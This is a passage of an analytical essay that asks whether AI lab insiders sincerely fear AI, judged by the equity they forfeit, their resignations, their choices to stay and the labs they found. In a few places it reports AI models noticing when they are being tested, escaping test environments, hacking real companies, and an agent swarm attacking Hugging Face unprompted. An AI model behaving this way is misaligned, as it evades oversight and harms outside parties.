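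Large losses also hurt disproportionately more than small ones. Economists often assume that people care about percentage changes in their wealth, so that falling from $1 million to $500,000 is as bad as falling from $500,000 to $250,000. On that assumption, a 50 percent chance of losing 85 percent of one's wealth, which is an average loss of 42.5 percent, is as bad as a certain loss of 61 percent (which leaves 39 percent, the square root of 0.15).

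By not signing a non-disparagement agreement, Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI, which makes his net sacrifice smaller. Some people concerned with AI safety argued at the time that nobody bound by such an agreement with a leading AI company should run a safety organisation or work on policy. If others shared that view, signing would have closed off the careers he was best placed to pursue. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development, and he could hardly do that job well without this freedom.

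Still, this would have been a poor bargain for someone who merely wanted a career as a critic. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not yet know what he wanted to say about the company and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was willing to lose equity to keep the option of speaking out later, which makes most sense if he thought OpenAI might one day do something so serious that he would need to do so.

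Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether giving up the equity was worth it. Another participant in the online discussion asked whether his freedom to speak would do more good than giving the money away. Someone who sincerely believed AI was dangerous could have signed the agreement, kept the equity and donated the proceeds to AI safety research, so signing would not have shown that a person lacked that belief.

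The policy change also made later refusals to sign much weaker evidence. An employee who declined in June 2024 had Altman's public promise that their vested equity was safe, so they risked much less by refusing than they would have a few weeks earlier.

### Refusing after a dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in early 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave in a podcast interview that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He shared it with a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who he says mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident,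 and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The leaders were unhappy that he did, and HR gave him a formal warning.

According to Aschenbrenner, when OpenAI fired him several months later, it gave a different incident as the immediate reason. He had shown outside researchers a document about safety and security preparations, and OpenAI told him that a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 was sensitive. Press reports had already said that OpenAI fired him for leaking. Aschenbrenner says that he had removed anything sensitive, that sharing such documents was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", and that the company had published a similar timeline itself. He also says OpenAI told him that it fired him instead of warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

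Aschenbrenner says he gave up nearly $1 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms when he left. Unlike Kokotajlo, he does not seem to have got it back. Kokotajlo chose to leave a job he could have kept and then refused to sign, whereas OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, so his only choice was whether to sign. He would have lost his salary and future grants either way, so they cannot count as part of what he sacrificed for his beliefs.

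Someone who has just been fired also has reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with AI. Aschenbrenner had lost his job over an accusation he thought was unfair. Accepting a ban on criticising OpenAI might have made it very hard for him to tell his side, and future employers would have heard only that he leaked documents. If defending his reputation was worth more than $1 million to him, he would have refused even if he thought AI was harmless. Anger could also have led him to refuse.

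His main complaint was also about theft by foreign powers. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to worry about stolen models, but so does someone who simply sees AI as an important military technology and wants the United States to stay ahead.

Aschenbrenner's actions while he still had the job may be better evidence. He took some risk by sending the memo to the board over the heads of the company's leaders, and by refusing to sign the letter, signed by nearly all his colleagues, that demanded Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023. But it is unclear how much risk he saw in the memo. If colleagues had praised it, he may have expected a little irritation at most. He apparently did not think that sharing the other document was risky at all. If so, he lost far more than he expected, whereas Kokotajlo lost less than he expected. Ranking the two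 men by what they lost would therefore overrate the evidence from Aschenbrenner and underrate the evidence from Kokotajlo.

### Leaving before the cliff

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He accused both of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they must build it first because nobody else would act responsibly.

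He did not claim to be exposing a particular wrong. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to if the race went on. He finally left because of that pressure and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. They now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

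Many journalists wanted more from Coxon's post. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no documents or examples and proposed no legislation. This is a fair criticism of the post as whistleblowing. It matters less for judging his sincerity, because his central claim was about what his colleagues believed, and they could have contradicted it. Two who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

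His demands later became more specific. In September he suggested that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that at Stanford on 9 November he asked for a rule that no more than 5 percent of AI computing power go to training new models. An international body would enforce the rule by monitoring chips, and the slower pace would give researchers more time to work on alignment. He also wanted companies to release models in small steps to limit disruption to society. He wanted the public to pressure governments because he thought protests against individual companies were less effective.

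Coxon agreed with the sceptics about the companies themselves. He told the Stanford audience that the labs want to go as fast as possible and pay "lip service" to slowing down to keep their employees from leaving in large numbers. If he is right, a lab's public warnings may be insincere even though many of its researchers mean what they say, so evidence that the researchers are sincere does not show that the company is.

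Coxon had no Anthropic shares to give up, although Axios reported in its headline that he "gave up his equity to leave the company" and Forlini repeated that he had given up his shares. Coxon explained in the same Axios interview that he had been at Anthropic for four months and nothing vests before six, so he gave up the prospect of earning shares. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, which Forlini does not mention.

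Published dates for Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic disagree. Four months before the resignation would be early May 2026, but TechSpot (2026) reports that he moved in July, after exactly three years. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* says only that he moved "earlier this year". The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) places all three years at Anthropic, though the article correctly divides them between the two companies. Coxon's own account to Axios deserves the most weight. Whichever date is right, he left before the six-month cliff and took no Anthropic equity with him.

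The size of his grant is not public, so this example uses the same hypothetical grant as before, $4 million over four years, but with a six-month cliff. One-eighth, or $0.5 million, would vest after six months. The remaining $3.5 million would vest over another three and a half years of work.

Most of the $4 million was future pay for work that he now does not have to do, so his loss on that part is only the difference between that pay and whatever he earns or enjoys instead. His loss from leaving before the cliff is clearer. After four months he had done a twelfth of the work for the whole grant, which corresponds to about $333,000 in shares, but he received none of those shares because he left. If he had stayed two more months, he would have received the full $0.5 million. That is $250,000 in shares for each extra month, three times the normal rate, on top of his salary.

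| Month he joined | Months worked | Wait until the cliff | Shares for work already done | Shares per extra month until the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 4 | 2 months | $333,000 | $250,000 |
| July 2026 | 2 | 4 months | $167,000 | $125,000 |

The timing is the most informative thing about his departure. By the dates he gave, his first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before Anthropic listed. When he left in September, he could not have known the exact day of the listing, but he knew a share sale was coming. He could have waited, taken the shares and then published the same warning. An employee who was only bored or tired would probably have stayed two more months for half a million dollars.

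He may have left early because he could not stand to continue. Common Dreams cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which he said he was leaving because he did not want to participate. He may also have wanted to be more believable by not holding shares. He told Axios that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and Forlini praised him for this. If he foresaw that reaction, he gained credibility in return for part of what he gave up, so his net sacrifice was smaller. He could still have been sincere, because someone who really wanted to warn the public would want to be believed.

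The claim that he has nothing to gain is true of Anthropic's valuation, but he still owns part of OpenAI, its main rival, and would profit if talk of extinction raised the price of AI companies in general. But he is also asking for a law that would keep 95 percent of AI computing power out of training, which would probably hurt OpenAI badly. Governments seem unlikely to adopt it soon, so he risks little by asking, but it is an odd request for someone trying to raise the price of AI shares.

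That equity probably also made it easier for Coxon to leave. He has not said how much he holds, but he spent most of three years at OpenAI, where stock awards are very large. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned. Coxon could give up more money than Kokotajlo did and still be less affected by the loss.

His promise to leave the industry may cost him the most. A pretraining researcher with experience at both companies could expect generous offers from their competitors, and a new employer might well have made up for the lost grant. By ruling out those offers, he gave up far more than the shares he was two months from receiving. But he can change his mind, so his September announcement was only a statement of intent, and the evidence gets stronger the longer he stays away.

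At Stanford, however, when a professor asked what career advice he would give students, he said that technically minded people had about a year left to contribute at labs like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own development. His answer suggests that he thinks it is acceptable for some people to work there. That fits with his original appeal, which urged lab researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

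### Free speech and fear of AI

Refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement is direct evidence that a person wants to be free to criticise the company. People who think the company is endangering the world often want that freedom, but so do people with complaints about pay, privacy or a bullying manager. Some people also object to such agreements on principle. A researcher who fears AI but trusts the employer to handle it well could sign without much regret.

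Refusing to sign is weaker evidence that a leaver believes AI is dangerous than that they care strongly about speaking freely, and an invented example illustrates how much weaker. Suppose half of the leavers who care strongly about speaking freely refuse to sign, as do 5 percent of the others. Someone who cares strongly is then ten times as likely to refuse. Suppose also that 40 percent of leavers who believe AI is dangerous care that strongly, compared with 20 percent of those who don't believe it. Then 23 percent of believers refuse (half of 40 percent, plus 5 percent of the other 60), as do 14 percent of non-believers. The likelihood ratio for the belief is therefore 23/14, or about 1.6. If there are as many believers as non-believers, 81 percent of the people who refuse care strongly about speaking freely, and 62 percent believe AI is dangerous.

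Refusing is not necessarily stronger evidence when more money is at stake. Suppose refusing becomes so expensive that only people who care strongly about speaking freely still do it, and only half of them. Then 20 percent of believers and 10 percent of non-believers refuse, a ratio of 2. More money cannot raise the ratio in this example, because believers are only twice as likely as non-believers to care strongly about speaking freely.

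The example assumes that everyone who cares about free speech cares equally, but a very high price would deter people with minor grievances first. Someone might give up $10,000 for the right to complain about a manager, but would be unlikely to give up 85 percent of their family's wealth. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore better evidence that he believes AI is dangerous than the ratio of 2 would suggest, especially as he had already quit because he did not trust OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly. Aschenbrenner's refusal is weaker evidence, because he also had his own dismissal to argue about. Coxon's case rests on his giving up the work itself, not on an agreement of this kind. That is more direct evidence that he thinks the work is dangerous, although a researcher could also quit because he distrusted the two companies and thought a more careful one could do the work safely.

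## Resigning in protest, and staying with the same belief

Public resignations are the best-known evidence that insiders believe what they say about AI. But they are rare, and anyone who treats them as proof of belief also has to explain why others who profess the same belief stay at the labs or join them. Evan Hubinger publicly endorsed the warning Coxon gave on leaving Anthropic, and kept working there. In the same week Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls it, although he did not think the industry was on track to make AI acceptably safe.

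### What a resignation takes away

A researcher who resigns gives up future pay and unvested equity, though a rival lab may replace both. They also lose access to unreleased models and to the people who know how those models behave, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

Influence inside the company is harder to value. Someone who thinks AI is harmless loses little by giving up a say in how the company tests its models, but someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may value that influence more than anything else about the job. Believing that AI is dangerous can therefore be a reason to stay as well as a reason to leave.

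In the earlier invented example, leaving cost a researcher $2 million and brought in outside rewards worth $0.5 million. A believer also valued the relief of no longer contributing at $3 million, so they gained $1.5 million overall and resigned. Now suppose the believer also values their influence over safety at $2 million. Leaving would make them $0.5 million worse off, so they stay, just as a non-believer would. If managers then stop listening and the influence is worth only $1 million, the believer would gain $0.5 million by leaving, so they resign, even though they think AI is just as dangerous as before. The resignation is still evidence that they hold the belief, but its timing suggests they lost influence.

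### Five departures

The best-known departures before Coxon's differ a good deal in what they cost and in the complaint behind them.

| Person | Role | Stated reason | Likely cost | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (May 2023) | Vice president and engineering fellow, Google | To speak freely about AI's dangers; also his age | Small, since he was ready to retire | Retired from industry |
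| Jan Leike (May 2024) | Co-leader of a safety team, OpenAI | Safety had lost out to products | Unvested equity, which a new employer could replace | Anthropic, the same month |
| Steven Adler (late 2024) | Safety lead, OpenAI | Fear of the pace of AI and of the race to build it | Future pay | Independent writing on AI |
| Mrinank Sharma (February 2026) | Head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | Unclear; wrote of values and of several world crises | Future pay | Hoped to study poetry |
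| Zoë Hitzig (February 2026) | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Future pay | Not announced |

When Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at 75, he told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He told the BBC that it was time to retire, and told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for technical work that involves remembering a lot of details. He also denied that he was protesting against his employer. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

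If Hinton would have retired within a year or so anyway, leaving early cost him perhaps a year's pay, which was probably a small loss given that Google had bought his start-up for $44 million a decade before. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that he believes AI is dangerous. His regret is better evidence, because few scientists cast doubt on the work that made them famous unless something is troubling them.

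Leike's complaint was more pointed. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was working on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time before reaching a breaking point (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His case resembles that of the invented researcher whose managers stop listening. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributes much the same complaint to two key members of the team, but Sutskever, who left at the same time as Leike, had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach by the time Nolan wrote.

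Leike kept building AI after he resigned. Within the month he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, to continue similar research, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. He could expect a new equity grant there, so even if he lost unvested equity at OpenAI, the expected cost of leaving was modest. Anthropic's later rise to a value above $1 trillion probably made the move very profitable, but he could not have known that in 2024, so it should not count against him.

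Leike did take one risk by publishing his criticism on 17 May 2024, the day before Altman promised that vested equity was safe. If he had not yet signed OpenAI's exit papers, the company could still have cancelled his units.

Senior researchers also change labs for reasons unrelated to safety. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026, and a columnist at Fortune (2026) doubted he would have moved unless he saw a better scientific opportunity. Leike's destination is therefore no evidence of his motive. His public complaint is mainly evidence that he thought OpenAI was careless, and he evidently did not think building advanced AI was wrong in itself.

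Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years and announced it the following January. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble", said that no lab had solved alignment, and described himself as "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He did not accuse OpenAI of any specific wrongdoing. Four years is a common vesting period, so he may have earned all of his first grant by then, and Altman's promise protected his vested shares. He mostly gave up future pay, but he did not recover it by joining another lab. Because he also stated the danger plainly, his departure is better evidence than Leike's of a belief that AI is dangerous, though Leike's is better evidence about OpenAI.

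Sharma's letter to his colleagues is much harder to interpret. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and blamed AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he did not specify why he was leaving, but said he had often seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". Semafor took this to mean that the safety team was under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, which would make it a criticism of Anthropic. But someone leaving a hospital or a government department could write the same sentence about values. He hoped to study poetry, so he probably wasn't seeking a better offer from a competitor. His sacrifice seems real, but it is unclear which belief he made it for.

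Hitzig announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay the same week. She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plans for advertising and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Someone who thought extinction was impossible could have written that essay, so her resignation is good evidence that she objected to the advertising and almost no evidence that she holds the AI risk belief. But *Entrepreneur* counted her in a single wave of alarmed departures, along with two co-founders of xAI whose reasons it did not give. Grouping departures this way makes the evidence for the AI risk belief look stronger than it is.

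### How many leave

These five are a tiny fraction of the people who leave AI labs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67 percent of OpenAI's. At OpenAI's rate, about 18 percent leave each year. Most of those who left said nothing in public about extinction.

OpenAI's safety staff seem to have left faster than the company's usual rate. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the employees who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were gone, according to Nolan. If that took about a year, they left at roughly two and a half times the usual rate. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and because people also leave a team when it loses resources or leaders. The other safety staff, who had done the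 same kind of work and presumably had similar fears, were still there.

Anthropic kept more of its recruits than OpenAI did, even though its researchers have been unusually open about expecting a possible catastrophe. This is some evidence against the view that people who believe AI is dangerous naturally quit. Anthropic's researchers may have stayed because they trusted their employer more, or because their shares were rising in value. The retention figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

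### Those who agreed and stayed

Besides giving a number, Hubinger wrote in his reply to Coxon that Anthropic was doing its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. This would be odd marketing, because Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation as the careful lab, and the man in charge of its alignment research was admitting that it did not know how to do the most important part. He may have wanted to justify a larger budget for his team, but he could have asked for that in private.

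Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and mentioned models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and hacked real companies (Nolan). He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also wrote that concern rises with seniority, but gave no figures. That claim is harder to use as evidence. Senior people see more of the unreleased models, so their concern might reflect better information. But they also tend to hold more shares, so anyone who thinks the warnings are meant to raise valuations would expect the same pattern.

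The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, agreed that Coxon's account was broadly accurate, and that two OpenAI safety employees wrote that the labs should slow down. On 13 September, Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with ..." (quoted in paddo, 2026).

The day before, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this might outpace people's ability to control the result. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an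 extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is too harsh on the essay, in which Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators might find something embarrassing, so the commitment carries some risk for the company. But the remark to CNN is weak evidence of what Amodei personally believes, because three of his own researchers had already endorsed Coxon's account, and contradicting them would probably have been more awkward than agreeing.

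Far more people had already expressed concern without leaving. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, the total was 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of AI development carried out by AI.

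Amodei signed the letter, as did Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so OpenAI researchers who signed were endorsing words their employer had helped write. The signers also asked for less than some headlines suggested, since they wanted the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Someone worried only about cyberattacks could have signed sincerely.

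The letter does suggest how rarely concern leads to resignation. Even if ten of the 1,324 signers had quit in protest within a year, that would be less than 1 percent, below the 2 percent the earlier example assumed for believers.

### "They would not build it"

Many people don't believe lab employees who say AI is dangerous but stay in their jobs. They argue that anyone who thought their work might kill everyone would stop doing it. Goedecke reports a more extreme version, in which true believers would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. The extreme version is easy to answer, since most people who think an industry is deadly still refuse to commit violence against it, and destroying one data centre would not stop the others. The milder version is harder to dismiss, because quitting is legal and lab employees can afford it better than most people.

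Insiders usually answer that AI will be built whether or not they help. Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everybody held back. The signers of the July letter acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. Adler had said when he announced his departure that rivals that cut corners put pressure on responsible labs, so everybody speeds up. Marks starts from almost the same premise as Adler but stayed.

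That premise alone does not justify helping. If a lab can easily replace a researcher who leaves, the departure does little to slow AI down. But staying also does little good unless the replacement would be less careful. Insiders therefore also need to argue that it is better for cautious people to be at the front of AI development, and they have at least three versions of this argument.

Goedecke describes the boldest argument for staying. Many AI researchers think that the first system able to improve itself will quickly surpass all others and could then stop anyone else from building one. They also think that such a system, if properly aligned, could save humanity from other dangers. On this view, the world gets only one attempt, and a person who could make it go well has a duty to build the system first.

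An invented example shows when this works. Suppose five equally matched labs are racing, and the winner has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careless and a 15 percent chance if it is careful. If all five are careless, the risk is 30 percent. If one is careful, the risk falls to 27 percent. But suppose the careful lab's entry intensifies the race, so that every lab has less time for safety and both probabilities rise by a sixth, to 35 and 17.5 percent. The total risk is then 31.5 percent, so the careful lab's entry has made a catastrophe more likely, even though the lab is still twice as safe as its rivals.

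If the careful lab is far enough ahead to have a 60 percent chance of winning, the total is 24.5 percent even with the more intense race. The argument is much stronger for a leader than for one of many competitors, which gives every lab that believes it a reason to hurry.

Amodei (2026) rejects this version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He explains that what he calls the Race to the Top means setting an example that competitors have to follow, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His evidence comes from recruiting. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works better for a leading company and that being in the lead also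 speeds up the field.

The mechanism is plausible, but interest does not guarantee adoption. Coxon thinks the labs humour their employees with "lip service" about slowing down. Both accounts could be true, since a company afraid of losing staff can keep them with real safeguards or with reassuring words.

Pachocki makes a narrower case in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He says the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument gives safety researchers a good reason to stay, but it becomes more persuasive with every dangerous system the labs build, so it could justify almost any amount of building.

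### The convenient argument

All three versions lead to a conclusion that suits the people who offer them, because they can keep some of the best-paid and most admired jobs in the world and regard staying as a duty. Hinton saw this temptation in himself, telling *The New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's company, Anthropic. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants, at least for argument's sake, that the concern is genuine, but he does not want the industry to police itself.

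The reply is serious, but it applies to only one of the stayers' beliefs. Pay and prestige give a researcher much more motive to believe "my lab makes the world safer" than to believe "this technology may kill my family", which would make the money harder to enjoy. A researcher could sincerely fear AI and still deceive themselves about whether their own job helps. The reply does show that staying is no sacrifice, so nobody can cite it as a costly signal.

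A better test is whether anything would make insiders give up the argument. Some did give it up. Kokotajlo quit when he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and Leike left when he thought the company's priorities could not be changed from inside. The companies have a weaker record. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but in that passage he does not describe what would convince it. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on safeguards for more powerful models. But Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after their models acted without authorisation. OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

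The argument also applies better to some jobs than to others. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he could hardly tell himself that his daily work made them safer. Hubinger can tell himself that because he works on alignment. This may partly explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although Leike, Adler and Sharma all worked on safety and left.

### Joining with the same belief

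Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit research centre and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board and is not on OpenAI's staff.

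In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that he was joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He also asked people to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can check, which is sensible because his presence on the board might otherwise reassure them.

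Joining the OpenAI board brought Christiano prestige and access, but it also limited his government work and angered some of his peers. He still advises the government's AI testing centre but now has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. In a discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the web forum LessWrong, one researcher who had also been affiliated with OpenAI announced that he had resigned from Constellation, a group of AI safety researchers in which Christiano is influential. The researcher argued that AI companies had captured the safety movement and that Christiano was in effect promising not to discuss them honestly. Another participant thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions, even if that limited what they could say publicly, while others remained independent.

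Financial interest does not seem to explain Christiano's decision. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be Christiano writes that he has no OpenAI equity and that he signed the company's standard exit agreement, the kind Kokotajlo refused. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentions a different suspicion, that AI companies hire government officials to influence regulation. Even if that was why OpenAI wanted him, he could have accepted for the reason he gave.

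It is unclear how much he can do. Participants in the discussion quoted an agreement with California's attorney general under which the committee can halt a model's release. But one of them pointed out that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and using it internally, before any release.

The fear that he would go quiet has not come true so far. In November, speaking as a private citizen, he argued that the labs should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the work (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His estimate of about 10 percent for an AI takeover in the next year is more than double his September estimate for a loss of control, though the two may not be quite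 the same event.

Joining a board is poor evidence that someone believes AI is dangerous, because plenty of people who don't believe it would accept the seat. His public call for the company to stop some of its central work is better evidence, because it could lose him the goodwill he needs there.

### When one belief leads to three choices

Leaving a lab, staying at one and joining one cannot all be evidence that a person believes AI is dangerous, though defenders of the insiders sometimes treat every choice as a sign of sincerity. On this view, Coxon left because he was afraid, Hubinger stayed to make AI safer because he was afraid, and Christiano joined for the same reason. Each explanation may be true. But the probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 100 percent among believers and also among non-believers, so if believers are more likely to take some actions, they must be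 less likely to take others.

Here is an invented example of what employees might do over a year:

| What the employee does | Believers | Non-believers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns in protest | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Leaves without comment | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Stays and warns the public | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Stays and says nothing | 63% | 79.5% | 0.8 |

In total, 83 percent of believers and 84.5 percent of non-believers stay, so staying alone is almost uninformative. The useful evidence is what people say while they stay and what they risk by saying it. In this example, a public warning from a current employee is as informative as a resignation. That might have been realistic for an employee who contradicted the company a few years ago, but it greatly overstates the evidence from a signature on a letter that the company helped to write. If 15 percent of non-believers would also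 sign such a letter, the ratio for warning the public drops to 1.33.

The three choices don't show how strongly each person held the belief either. Hubinger stayed while estimating the risk at above 10 percent over ten years, and Christiano joined while estimating it at 15 percent over only three, so Christiano may well have been the more worried. Whether people leave, stay or join often depends on whether they think their presence makes the outcome better. Money and friendship can easily distort that belief, and outsiders have almost no way to check it.

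Staying would be more informative if insiders announced in advance what would make them leave. A researcher might promise to resign if the company released a model that had failed a particular safety test. Someone who only wanted to sound concerned could make the same promise, but would be embarrassed if the company released such a model and they stayed.

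## Founding rival labs in the name of safety

An insider who distrusts their employer but still wants to build AI can start a rival company. Seven people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Both companies promised to put safety first. Their founders gave up good jobs, but most are now far richer than the people who resigned and stayed out of the industry.

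### Leaving OpenAI in 2021

The seven quit in January 2021, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic just as long and people often call him a co-founder, but the company does not count him as one in its share filing.

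Dario Amodei explained why he and others left OpenAI in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that they left because they objected to selling AI or to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Any ambitious researcher who expected to run a lab better than its current leaders could give the same reason as someone who thought AI was dangerous.

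Anthropic's founders gave up salaries and future equity at OpenAI, which had recently built GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day. But researchers with their record could easily have found other jobs if the new company had failed. The founders also had investors, so they were not living on their savings. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on AI risk for years. The founders' fear of AI, or at least their reputation for it, probably helped them raise that money.

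It is harder to say what they could have expected to earn. ChatGPT was almost two years away, and nobody had yet made a fortune from language models. Here is an invented forecast for a founder who would end up with 1.4 percent of the company, which is about what each of the seven owns now:

| Outcome | Chance | Value of the company | Value of 1.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 70% | $0 | $0 |
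| Modest success | 25% | $1 billion | $14 million |
| Large success | 4.9% | $20 billion | $280 million |
| Success on today's scale | 0.1% | $1.5 trillion | $21 billion |

The average is about $38 million, and more than half of it comes from the one-in-a-thousand outcome. A founder who gave up $1 million a year at OpenAI and returned to a similar job after four years would have lost at most $4 million. Somebody who cared only about money might well have accepted this gamble, even though it fails seven times in ten.

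People who feared AI in 2021 would have made a higher forecast, because they expected AI to become immensely powerful, and a company that controls immensely powerful technology is likely to be worth a lot. If a founder had put the chance of the last outcome at 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the average would have been over $1 billion. The main weakness of founding a lab as a costly signal is that the belief that makes AI frightening also makes founding a lab look lucrative. Founding one is good evidence that the founders expected AI to be powerful, but a person can expect that without thinking it dangerous.

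### The founders' stakes

Most of the founders' wealth is very recent. Forbes estimated that each was worth about $3.7 billion in January 2026, five years after they left OpenAI (cited in Fortune, 2026).

| Date | Price used | One founder's stake |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $183 billion for the whole company | $3.7 billion |
| May–June 2026 | $58.90 a share | about $14 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | $83 a share, the offering price | about $20 billion |
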